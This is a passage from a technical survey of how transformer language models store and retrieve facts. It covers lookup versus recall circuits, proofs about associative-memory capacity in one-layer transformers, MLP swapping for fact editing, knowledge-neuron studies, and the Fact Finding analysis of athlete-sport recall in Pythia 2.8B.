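The lookup circuit resembles recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J in that a head at the final position attends to an earlier position and retrieves the answer. But a key such as C is a single token that needs no enrichment, and no MLP has to supply any information. The answer also has its own position, so attending to that position is enough to select it. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last subject token holds many attributes, and attending to it doesn't determine which one the head extracts. The memorised Shakespeare pairs are not much closer to facts, because a single character is enough to predict the next one, with no separate relation to combine with it.

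### Both tasks in one format

Ni and colleagues combined lookup and recall in a benchmark called Generalized Associative Recall. They describe associative recall as having two links, one from the repeated key to its earlier copy and one from the value to the answer. In the prompt H 1 C 4 M 7 C, both links join identical tokens. The benchmark can replace either link with a relation the model must recall. To complete "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", a model must find Mary's dog in the prompt and recall that a dog is an animal.

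They tested ten pretrained models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, on 384 variants of the task. GPT-4 averaged 71.5 percent. Accuracy fell as more of the links required stored knowledge. When both links required it and the sentence was also negated, even GPT-4 scored below 40 percent. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems.

Ni and colleagues traced how Vicuna-33B, a pretrained 60-layer model from the Llama family, solves eight such tasks. They used attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching. In a task with "car" in the prompt and "vehicle" as the answer, induction heads carried information about "car" to the repeated name, and other heads passed it to the final position. There it helped a last group of heads attend back to "car" and retrieve "vehicle". In a negated task that asked for the object itself, different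 heads performed this last step. The circuit seems to combine an induction-style search with a form of attribute extraction.

They then forced some of the heads to attend to the expected positions. This brought Vicuna-33B close to the accuracy of the larger Llama 3 70B, and above it on negated prompts, which is causal evidence that failing to find the right position often limits performance. They left out the heads that make the last step, because those vary with the relation, so no intervention tested the step from "car" to "vehicle", which needs stored knowledge. It is still unknown whether the vector at "car" already contained "vehicle" when the heads read it.

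### When the prompt contradicts the weights

A false statement in the prompt makes lookup and recall compete. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 and Pythia models a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital. They tested 62,992 combinations of country and false capital. The Pythia models gave the memorised capital more often when the country was common in their training text, and were less likely to give the false city when that city was common. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the memorised answer more often, starting with the most common countries.

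Yu and colleagues also looked for heads that promote one of the two answers. In Pythia 1.4B, they multiplied the value vector of one "memory head" in layer 15 by −0.7. The model then gave the city from the prompt in 88 percent of cases and the memorised one in 4 percent. A negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, so the experiment shows how far this head can steer the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on it. Steering the model towards the memorised answer was harder.

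Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, used a wider range of facts, with 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". They chose facts that the model completes correctly without the false sentence. When the false sentence was included, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 4 percent of cases and Pythia 6.9B in 30 percent. Measured with the logit lens, the true answer's score rises in early layers at the subject's position, where the first MLP adds to it, while the false answer's score is highest at the position where that answer appears in the prompt. This evidence fits the contrast between recall and lookup, but it is correlational.

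They found that two heads in GPT-2 small account for about 70 percent of the total contribution from heads that favour the true answer. Both attend mainly to "Google" and lower its score, but do little to raise the score of "Apple". Removing them cut the share of true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 percent. Multiplying their attention to the false word by five raised the share to 50 percent, and the same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B had a similar effect. The model answers "Apple" in these cases because the heads suppress "Google", so some other part of the model must supply "Apple".

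The memory head in Pythia 1.4B might also work by suppressing a copied word. Yu and colleagues selected heads by the difference between the scores for "Warsaw" and "London", which a head can increase by lowering the score for "London" as well as by raising the score for "Warsaw". However, they also inspected the head's weights and found that it promotes geographic information, which favours retrieval. In any case, a model that resists a false statement may be suppressing a copied word, so its resistance is weak evidence about how it recalls the fact.

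### Inferring the relation from examples

The prompts with false statements still spell out the relation. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that leave it out, such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," with the answer "Greece". The examples show that the answer should be a country, but the model has to recall which country the Parthenon is in.

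A two-layer toy model was trained on 256 invented subjects, each with eight types of attribute. In training, a long run of filler tokens separated the subject from the attribute, and the statistical pattern of those tokens indicated the attribute type. The model learned the facts but scored near zero when the prompt indicated the type only through examples. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it also answered correctly for the other half. Fine-tuning hadn't taught it those facts, so it must have learned a new way to retrieve facts it already stored. The output of the second attention layer now clustered by attribute type. Shifting that output towards the average for another type changed the answer to that type, which is causal evidence that the model uses this output to select the type.

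Vasudeva and colleagues worked out a circuit with no MLP for a simpler version with explicit relation tokens. The circuit adds up points for each candidate, which works when each relation has its own set of answers. A relation head adds one point to every country, and the subject head subtracts one point from every attribute that doesn't belong to the Parthenon, so only Greece stays above zero. In this circuit, fine-tuning leaves the subject head's stored facts unchanged but changes the relation head to read "Canada" and "Italy" from the examples instead of a relation token. The heads of a trained model closely matched this design, but training from other random starting points could produce a subject head that promotes the Parthenon's own attributes.

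Separate answer sets also mean that "Canada" alone reveals the type. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, all relations share one pool of answers, so the model has to track which subject goes with which answer. If it attends equally to all four example tokens, it can't distinguish the correct pairing from the swapped one, because the four vectors have the same sum either way. The trained model avoids this by attending more to one pair than the other, with equal attention to the two members of each pair. Unlike an induction head, it doesn't search for a repeated token. Fine-tuning often needed only eight examples, but the training also supplied the relation as an intermediate step.

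Both studies analysed small models trained from scratch, and *Fine-Tuning Dynamics* leaves pretrained transformers to future work. The closest evidence from a pretrained model is the Vicuna-33B circuit. Each prompt included one worked example, and some heads carried signals from its answer to the new question. But the prompts also stated the relation in words, so Vicuna didn't have to infer it.

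## A one-layer transformer that stores triples in its weights

In the lookup tasks, the prompt contained the answer or examples that pointed to it. Nichani and colleagues gave the model only a subject and a relation. They hand-designed two sets of weights that let a one-layer transformer supply the answer, and proved how many facts each can hold. They also trained models of the same kind to see how many facts they hold in practice.

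### The task

In the experiments, each prompt has 32 tokens, consisting of one subject token, one relation token, 29 random noise tokens, and a closing token at the end. The subject and relation can appear anywhere before the closing token, and the model predicts the answer at the closing token.

With S subjects and R relations, there are S·R facts. Each fact has one answer, which comes from a set of at most D answers specific to its relation. D is 8 in the main experiments, so subjects often share an answer. With 32 subjects, an average of four share each answer to a given relation.

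### A matrix that stores pairs

Both designs rely on associative memories, so it helps to start with a simpler problem, in which each of N inputs x has one correct output f(x). Every input has a random unit vector e and every output a random unit vector u, all with d dimensions. The memory is a single matrix:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

The matrix that matches tokens in an induction head has the same form. To read the memory, one multiplies W by the vector of an input x and compares the result with the vector of each output y:

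score of y = u_yᵀ W eₓ = Σ_z (u_yᵀ u_f(z)) (e_zᵀ eₓ)

If y is the correct output, the term for z = x is exactly 1. Each of the other terms is the product of two overlaps between unrelated random vectors. A typical overlap is about 1/√d, so a typical product is about 1/d. The products have random signs and partly cancel, so N of them add up to about √N/d. The correct output therefore scores 1, give or take √N/d.

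If d is 100, this interference is about 0.2 for 400 pairs and about 1, as large as the signal, for 10,000 pairs. The limit is thus near d², the number of entries in W. Exactly orthogonal vectors would cause no interference, but only d of them fit into d dimensions, so the memory could hold only d pairs. Allowing some interference raises the limit by a factor of about d.

The correct output has to score higher than every wrong one, which makes the requirement somewhat stricter. In the proof, the difference between its score and that of a given wrong output averages 1, with a variance of roughly 2/d + 2N/d². For 400 pairs and 100 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.32. If the interference is roughly normal, a given wrong output scores higher than the correct one less than once in a thousand comparisons. But each input has 399 wrong outputs, so the memory would still get some pairs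 wrong. To store every pair, d² has to exceed N by a factor that grows with a power of log N.

The proof also requires that no two inputs share an output. Suppose k inputs share an output y, which is wrong for x. Each adds a single overlap of about 1/√d to the score of y, instead of a product of two overlaps, and together they add about √(k/d). With 100 dimensions, 100 such inputs are enough to match the signal. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to about d in this case. Real facts often share answers, as in CounterFact, so a plain matrix of this kind is a poor model of how a language model could store them.

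### An MLP that stores more pairs

An MLP can reduce the interference. In the version that Nichani and colleagues sketch, the first layer compares the input with m random directions, one for each hidden unit. They choose the second layer so that the output is approximately

F(eₓ) ≈ Σ_z u_f(z) (e_zᵀ eₓ)ᵏ

This is the output of the matrix, except that the overlap between inputs is raised to a power k. The overlap of a vector with itself remains 1, while an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.01 for k = 2 and 0.001 for k = 3. The approximation is good only with enough hidden units, so their number limits how many pairs the MLP can store. This limit is about m·d pairs, again up to logarithmic factors. With 100 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, that is on the order of 100,000 pairs, compared with 10,000 for the matrix. The full proof uses a more technical variant of the same idea.

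Experiments with both memories agreed with these limits. When each input had its own output, d² had to grow in proportion to N log N for the trained matrices, and m·d had to grow at that rate for the trained MLPs. When the inputs shared only 32 outputs, the number of pairs an MLP could store still grew in proportion to m·d.

Storing one of M possible outputs for each of N inputs takes at least N log M bits, however the weights are arranged. Both memories come within logarithmic factors of that bound, so no other method could do much better.

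### Two ways to store a triple

In the full task, attention must first separate the subject and relation from the noise. Both designs divide the subjects and relations among the attention heads. From the closing token, each head attends only to the subjects and relations assigned to it. If the prompt contains none of them, the head attends to the closing token itself and contributes nothing.

In the attention-only design, the heads also store the facts. When a head finds "France", its value matrix turns the vector for France into the sum of the vectors for all of France's attributes. The head that finds "capital" produces the sum of the vectors for all capitals. The model then adds the two outputs, which for a prompt with "France" and "capital" gives these scores:

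| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| France's president | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Italy's president | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interference blurs these numbers, but the proof limits the error to 1/5 for each head. The correct answer therefore scores at least 8/5 and every other candidate at most 7/5. (The published proof has the second inequality the wrong way round, but the bounds just before it imply this one.)

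These weights store that Paris goes with France and that Paris is a capital, but not that Paris is the capital of France. This is enough only because each relation has its own answers. Suppose the relations were instead a person's native language and the language they write in, and someone grew up speaking French but writes in English. Both languages are attributes of this person and possible answers to either relation, so they tie at 2 points whichever relation the prompt contains.

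In the second design, the heads store nothing and simply pass on the two vectors. The MLP at the closing token receives φ(s) + φ(r), where φ is the embedding of a token. In the proof, the heads first project the subject's vector and the relation's vector onto separate halves of the space, so the MLP can tell them apart. A stored fact about subject s′ and relation r′ then contributes to the output in proportion to

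(overlap of s with s′)ᵖ · (overlap of r with r′)ᵏ

with fixed powers p and k. This product is large only if the subject and the relation both match. France's president and the capital of Italy each match on one side, so they contribute almost nothing. The attention-only design adds the evidence from subject and relation, whereas the MLP in effect multiplies it.

For this reason, the MLP design doesn't need separate answer sets, and it would give the right language in the example above. The number of hidden units has to exceed the number of facts that share the same answer.

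The two designs also need different numbers of parameters. The MLP design needs m·d to be about S·R, the number of facts, and it needs enough attention parameters to find the tokens. The attention-only design needs d to be at least about the larger of R and D, and the combined width of the heads to be at least about S + R. That design is efficient if a relation has no more possible answers than there are relations. With 1,000 subjects, 10 relations and 500 possible answers to each, it would need on the order of 500,000 attention parameters for 10,000 facts.

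Attention could in principle do more than add points. A head could give its highest attention scores to every relation except "capital", and its next highest to the subjects. It would then read "France" only when the prompt asks for a capital, and could map France directly to Paris. Nichani and colleagues don't use such heads. Their design is one way to store facts without an MLP, and other attention-only models needn't have its weakness with shared answers.

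### What trained models store

To test the predicted capacity, Nichani and colleagues trained models of many sizes and searched for the largest random set of facts that each could learn to 99 percent accuracy. This number grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, whatever the ratio of attention to MLP parameters. They also kept the dataset fixed at 1,024 facts (32 subjects and 32 relations) and varied the sizes of attention and the MLP separately. A model with a small MLP could still reach almost full accuracy if it had more attention parameters. The reverse also held, except that accuracy suffered when attention was too small, even with a large MLP. This fits the theory, since attention has to find the subject and relation in either design.

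The trade-off suggests that both parts of the layer can store facts. But these experiments measured only accuracy, so they can't show which part stores a given fact when both are large. The steady growth in capacity can't distinguish the two designs either, because capacity should grow steadily in both when relations have few possible answers. Nichani and colleagues don't settle whether larger models use similar memories.

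Nichani and colleagues also studied the order in which a model learns, using a simpler model with orthogonal embeddings, no softmax in its attention, and no MLP. If there are many more subjects than relations, the weights for the relations grow first. For a while, the model's predictions depend only on the relation, and each answer's probability matches how often it occurs with that relation. When prompted for the capital of France, the model would output the capital of a random country. They call this a form of hallucination.

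In an experiment with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation, the loss started at the value for guessing among all the answers. It then plateaued at log 8, the value for guessing among the answers to the right relation, before falling to zero. The model learns to use the relation first because each relation appears in a quarter of the prompts, while each subject appears in only a sixteenth. The theorem requires at least 128 subjects in this case, so the plateau also occurs well outside its conditions. A model with ordinary attention and random embeddings went through a similar stage, and larger toy models trained on invented biographies also have plateaus.

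### Learning from long prompts and limited data

The capacity proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem with a simpler task that leaves out the relation. A special vector marks one token in a sequence, and the model must output that token's partner. The model has random, overlapping embeddings and a limited number of training examples, and it learns in three gradient steps.

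For short sequences, the model reached the best possible capacity with hardly more examples than it needed to see every token once. Longer sequences were harder, because the model can confuse the marked token with the noise. In one set of attention-only experiments, where sequence length grew in proportion to the vocabulary size V, the number of parameters had to grow roughly as V², even though a memory for V pairs needs only about V parameters. The number of facts a model learns also depends on its training. With more training examples, the exponent fell from 2.02 to 1.42. Longer training also helped, and after 16 passes through the data the capacity was close to the best possible.

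Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, analysed a one-layer transformer whose attention and MLP are trained together. Each sequence has irrelevant context, followed by a subject, a relation and an answer. They proved that, under certain conditions, attention learns to suppress the context while the MLP learns the facts. Equal attention to every token would not work, because the context would outweigh the other tokens.

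In this design, only the MLP's first layer has trainable weights that can link a subject and relation to an answer. The attention part has no value matrix, so it can only pass on a weighted sum of the original embeddings, which are fixed and orthogonal. The result therefore doesn't prove that a model needs an MLP to store facts. The attention-only design above shows that a one-layer transformer with value matrices can store them without an MLP, at least when each relation has its own answers.

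Xu and Chen also used their model to study facts that a model stores but can't retrieve. After the first training stage, they fine-tuned it on questions that contain a subject and a format token in place of the relation. Fine-tuning on some of the facts also enabled the model to retrieve others, but only if the fine-tuning examples covered enough of the phrases that had expressed the relation in the first stage. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B on questions from the PopQA dataset showed the predicted trends. These results support the prediction about accuracy, but not the claim that the facts are in the MLP.

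### Replacing the MLP to change the facts

If an MLP stores a model's facts, one should be able to build a different MLP and insert it in its place. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) does this with one-layer models. In the paper, the key is the vector that identifies the fact to retrieve, and the value is the vector of the answer. One part of the new MLP maps each key to a compressed code for the value, and a linear layer then expands the code. This MLP needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the design by Nichani and colleagues to store the same number of facts.

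Part of the gain comes from choosing a better output than the correct answer's vector, which can fail when the answers' vectors have different lengths. Suppose the correct answer has vector v, of length 1, and a wrong answer has vector 2v. An output of v gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the wrong one 2. An output of −v gives them −1 and −2, so the correct answer scores higher. The size of MLP needed depends on how easily such outputs can separate the answers. Dugan and colleagues defined a measure of this that accounted for over 97 percent of the variation in size, for both trained and constructed MLPs.

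An MLP that stores every fact when tested alone may still fail inside a transformer. Dugan and colleagues had to modify the transformer block's architecture before it could learn to use a ready-made MLP. They also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use it.

In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this difficulty. Attention lets through a little of the surrounding noise, so the MLP doesn't receive the exact key. If the correct answer leads the next best by only a small margin, this error can change the prediction. They tested this on prompts that contain a single key among junk tokens and no relation. They trained attention first, froze it, and then inserted MLPs of different widths. Some of these MLPs gave the correct answer for every exact key, but the complete model still made mistakes until the MLP was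 wide enough to have a clear margin. The error from attention also grew with the number of junk tokens.

Their own MLP multiplies two random projections of the input, which amounts to squaring the overlaps between keys. For N facts, they proved that the smallest margin is at least

1 − C √(N log N / (m·d))

where C is a constant. As in the matrix memory, the correct answer starts with a lead of about 1, and interference from other facts reduces it. An MLP filled to capacity stores its facts with almost no margin to spare.

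The paper's title refers to another theorem, that any MLP, including one in a pretrained model, can be rewritten exactly as an associative memory of a set of example inputs and their outputs. But the theorem holds for almost any sufficiently varied set of examples, so it doesn't show what a particular MLP has learned or whether its inputs represent subjects, relations or both.

Garcia and colleagues also used MLP swapping to edit facts about who wrote which books. They trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen MLP that held the original facts, then replaced this MLP with one that held a revised set, leaving all other weights unchanged. A combined score measured whether the model gave the new answers, kept the unedited facts, and still gave the new answers when the prompt was reworded. With 10 percent of the facts edited, swapping scored 0.999 and AlphaEdit, a method that adjusts the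 existing weights, scored 0.550. On the other tokens, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2 percent.

Swapping is strong causal evidence that these facts are in the MLP, but the researchers put them there before the transformer learned to use it. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the transformer would have stored the facts by itself. The comparison with AlphaEdit also favours swapping, which replaces the entire memory and requires a complete list of its facts, something nobody has for a pretrained language model. Garcia and colleagues leave pretrained and multi-layer models to future work.

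*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) reports a weight swap in models that had learned where to store their data. The researchers trained one-layer models to memorise random sequences of 100 binary digits, then switched to a new set of sequences halfway through training. By the end, the models had forgotten the first set. When the researchers combined the final attention weights with the MLP weights saved just before the switch, accuracy on the first set rose above chance again.

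The MLP must therefore have stored at least part of those sequences, and attention trained on different data could still use what it stored. Other results suggest a similar split between attention and the MLP. A simple classifier could identify new sequences with over 80 percent accuracy from attention's output, but with less than 50 percent from the MLP's. The models also learned the second set faster than the first, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute partly to attention patterns that work for any sequence. Unlike the swap, which is a causal test, the classifier results are correlational. Neither the swap nor the classifier shows how a model would combine a subject with a relation, because a random sequence has neither.

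### What one layer makes impossible

The two hand-made designs give different answers to the questions about recall, and neither works like GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

| Question | Attention-only design | Attention and MLP design | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the subject assembled? | already one token | already one token | mostly at the last subject token |
| What stores the fact? | value matrices of the heads | MLP at the closing token | mainly early and middle MLPs, and some upper heads |
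| How does the relation reach the prediction? | as a sum of its possible answers | as its own vector | through attention, before the subject's information |
| What picks out the answer? | the sum of two scores | the MLP's response to the matching pair | mostly upper attention heads |

The first two columns describe weights that were proven to work rather than found in a trained model. The last column is based mostly on causal experiments.

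The MLP design combines the subject and relation and then looks up a single fact, whereas GPT-2 XL and GPT-J enrich the subject first. A one-layer transformer cannot use its MLP for enrichment because its attention runs before its MLP. The MLP could turn "France" into a list of attributes at the subject's position, but no later attention layer would carry the list to the closing token. Only the MLP output at the closing token affects the prediction, and information about both the subject and the relation is already available there.

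If a one-layer model stores facts in its MLP, its architecture requires the lookup to come after the merging, even if enrichment would be a better method. A model needs at least two layers for an MLP to enrich the subject and attention to then extract an attribute. The order in a one-layer model is therefore no reason to expect the same order in a model with 28 or 48 layers.

A one-layer transformer can still perform some enrichment. In the attention-only design, the subject head produces all of France's attributes at once, without using the relation. This is closer to subject enrichment in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J than anything in the MLP design, although the attributes come from value matrices and first appear at the closing token. The proofs keep the embeddings random, but training them would allow a subject's vector to carry its attributes from the start.

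The selection step differs more. In the attention-only design, the relation adds the same number of points to every capital, whatever the subject, and does not affect the subject head's output. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the relation may help determine which attribute the heads extract, as Geva and colleagues suggested, but their finding that extraction needs both the subject and the relation would also be consistent with a simple sum of the two contributions.

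Pretrained models may also do some merged lookups. The final position receives information about both the relation and the subject, so a later MLP there could combine them as in the second design. This might explain the extraction events that Geva and colleagues found in MLPs at that position. But their evidence is correlational, and the MLPs might only have strengthened an answer that attention had already delivered.

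## Searching Pythia 2.8B for a lookup table of athletes and sports

Nichani and colleagues proved that an MLP can hold many facts as an associative memory, but they designed its weights by hand. To find out whether a pretrained model's MLPs store facts this way, researchers have to examine their hidden units, or neurons. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) did this in Pythia 2.8B for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few layers but could not work out how those layers perform it. Earlier work had suggested that neurons would be easier to interpret.

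### Neurons as keys and values

Without its bias terms, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector, kᵢ and vᵢ are the input and output weights of neuron i, and f is an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero or nearly zero. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read each neuron as a memory cell. Its key kᵢ detects a pattern in the text, and its value vᵢ raises the scores of words likely to come next.

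The formula is true of any such MLP, whatever it has learned, so it isn't evidence that the MLP stores facts. It also uses "key" differently from the theory of associative memories, giving one to each neuron rather than to each stored fact, and in the theory there can be far more facts than neurons. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* treats the two as equivalent, but its example is the linear layer of Bietti and colleagues, where each character has its own vector, nearly orthogonal to the others.

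The evidence comes from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. For 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, the passages often ended with the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. Both kinds of pattern are much broader than a fact about one person.

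The values matched the keys less well. Even in the upper layers, the word a neuron promoted most was the next word of its top passage at most 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.0004 percent by chance. A single neuron also rarely determined a layer's output. Between 10 and 50 percent of neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68 percent of examples the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. All of this evidence is correlational.

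### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a stronger claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They studied BERT-base, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks and can read the words on both sides. For each neuron at the blank, they computed

score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where w is the neuron's normal activation and P gives the probability of the right answer for any activation. As written, the integral equals P(w) − P(0), the probability that the model would lose if the neuron were off. They kept neurons with high scores on most paraphrases of the same fact, which left an average of 4.13 per fact. That number says little about BERT, because they adjusted the threshold until the average fell between two and five.

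Turning off a fact's neurons lowered the answer's probability by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. These effects are causal, but they partly follow from how the neurons were chosen. The small overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two with different relations shared only 0.09.

They also edited facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new one's. BERT then gave the new answer for 34.4 percent of facts, and for none when they edited random neurons instead. But writing an answer into any neuron that is strongly active on the prompt could have this effect, whether or not the neuron stored the old fact.

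Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", in the same upper layers as the supposed fact neurons. Turning off the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plurals but doesn't require them. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together more than a rule of grammar. Turning off such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases.

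Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, Meng and colleagues' editing method. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of token expression, which shouldn't be called knowledge. This is a fair objection to the word "knowledge", but it isn't evidence against associative memory. A matrix that maps Canada to Rome doesn't necessarily map Rome to Canada, and one that maps "toothache" to "lawyer" will do the same for "tooth pain" only if the two phrases have similar enough vectors.

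Two further studies disagree about what turning off neurons shows. The 2023 paper *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* describes pairs of neurons that can stand in for each other. It identifies them by looking for cases where turning off either neuron makes little difference but turning off both lowers the answer's probability. Each neuron in a pair may also help recall other facts. If so, tests on one neuron at a time will miss part of what a model stores.

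*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that knowledge neurons don't store facts. In a replication on 20 prompts, eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 prompts, even though the answers included Paris, Jupiter and Au. Turning off each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons push the model towards function words and that the facts arrive through attention. However, the test covers few prompts and only one layer. The rise in probability is also surprising, because under the original formula, turning off a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the replication ranked them differently.

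### From a name to a sport

*Fact Finding* started with the behaviour of the whole model and narrowed the search step by step. The researchers, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave Pythia 2.8B a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the same sentence about another athlete with the sport missing. From several thousand names, they kept 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent. Because they tested so many names, some of the model's correct answers may be lucky guesses.

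They chose this task because a first name or a surname alone usually doesn't determine the sport. The model has to recognise the combination. To find the parts that matter, they patched one component at a time with its output for an athlete in another sport, and let the change affect only the direct path to the prediction. A small number of attention heads had most of the effect, and these mostly attended to the last token of the name. From this and further ablations they derived a simplified circuit:

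1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the earlier parts of the name to its last token. For names of two tokens, the result is close to a sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which one can read the sport.
3. Head 20 in layer 16 reads the sport. Its learned matrix, combined with the output vectors for the three sports, gives a linear classifier that needs no training of its own.

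The team applied this classifier to the last name token at different layers and removed more of the model each time.

| What remains before the classifier | Accuracy after layer 6 | Accuracy after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| the intact model | about 90% | 98% |
| no text before the name, and no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| the same, also without the MLP in layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

The full model scores 100 percent on these prompts because of how the team selected the athletes. Accuracy rises gradually with the number of layers, so layer 6 is more a convenient cutoff than a natural boundary. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 strongly affect what head 20 reads. The team suspects that these MLPs amplify a sport the model has already found, but did not establish this.

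Causal tracing did not show whether MLPs at the last subject token only assemble the name or also retrieve the fact. For these athletes they also retrieve it, because the sport is readable by layer 6 even when the model is given only the name, so no later component has to look it up. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe would give, since the classifier comes from the weights of a head that the model uses to answer. Some of the remaining errors probably occur because a long name can identify the athlete before its last token, just as "Mitsubishi" identifies Mitsubishi Electric.

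The experiments don't show how the model would use the relation to select an athlete's sport over their team or birthplace. Every prompt asks for a sport, and the worked example already shows what type of answer to give.

### Two hypotheses about the MLPs

The simplified circuit contained five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. Their input is the sum of vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but the vectors for their names add up to the same total as those for the invented players "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". Any linear score that is high for both real players must also be high for at least one of the invented ones. The MLPs therefore have to respond to the combination of two tokens, which requires their nonlinear activation functions.

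The MLP of Nichani and colleagues has the same problem with its subject and relation vectors. In Pythia, the two vectors are parts of a name, and the lookup happens at the subject, not at the end of the prompt.

*Single-step detokenization* is the simpler of two hypotheses that the team tested. A neuron can detect the name Michael Jordan by computing

ReLU(is Michael + is Jordan − 1)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The output is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. According to the hypothesis, many neurons do this independently, each for several athletes, and each adds everything the model knows about a person it detects. The third post in the series from Google DeepMind tests three consequences.

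If every neuron works directly from the name tokens, the five MLPs shouldn't depend on one another. The team tested this by replacing each MLP's contribution to each later MLP with its average. Performance fell significantly, especially when the replaced contribution came from MLP 2. This isn't decisive, because MLP 2 might only transform every name in some fixed way that the later layers rely on.

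A neuron that detects Michael Jordan should also matter equally for every fact about him. The team collected nine facts about him that the model could recall, including his college state, draft year and team, and ablated neurons one by one. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects of ablation were moderately correlated only between his draft year and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

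The last consequence concerns where the combination of first name and surname first appears. For any quantity E inside the model, the team measured

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(Keith Jordan) − E(Michael Smith) + E(Keith Smith)

using averages over many names in place of Keith and Smith. The excess is 0 if E simply adds up the two tokens, and positive if E responds specifically to their combination. Neurons that feed head 20 directly had a clear excess, but in the median case only about 23 percent of it came from the neuron's own activation function. Most of the combination had therefore taken place in earlier layers. The team warns that the experiment involved many subjective choices, but together the three results make the strong form of the hypothesis very unlikely.

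*Hash and lookup* allows intermediate steps. The first MLPs would give every name a code that looks random and is nearly orthogonal to all other codes, even those of names that share a token. Later MLPs would then map the codes to sports. This resembles the MLP memory of Nichani and colleagues, which also reduces the overlap between inputs before producing the output.

Under pure hashing, the sport should be unreadable in the first layers and then appear suddenly. The team trained new classifiers on 80 percent of the names at each layer and tested them on the rest. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. Pure hashing also doesn't depend on which names are real, but the MLPs produced longer output vectors for known names than for unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames.

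One successful prediction was that the early MLPs would break up the sum. By the team's measure, the outputs of most of these MLPs were 60 to 70 percent of the way to having no additive structure. The vector in the residual stream changed more slowly, from about 30 percent after layer 2 to 50 percent after layer 6. The team concludes that pure hashing is false but that a mixed version may be right, in which the early layers partly separate the names and already add some information about the sport. They admit that this version is very hard to disprove.

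### The baseball neuron

One neuron in layer 5 came close to having a clear meaning. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89 percent of the time. Head 20 turns the neuron's output into a higher score for baseball. Holding the neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85 to 75 percent.

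The neuron partly amplifies information about baseball that is already present. When the team removed the parts of its input weights that point in the baseball directions, the neuron could still separate the players, though less well, so amplification isn't its only function. It also activates on some unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia pages.

This neuron corresponds to an answer shared by many subjects, rather than to an individual fact. Its key has to match hundreds of different names, and the model usually still answers correctly without the neuron. A search for clearly interpretable neurons may find this type first, because an answer shared by hundreds of athletes leaves a recognisable pattern that a single athlete's sport doesn't.

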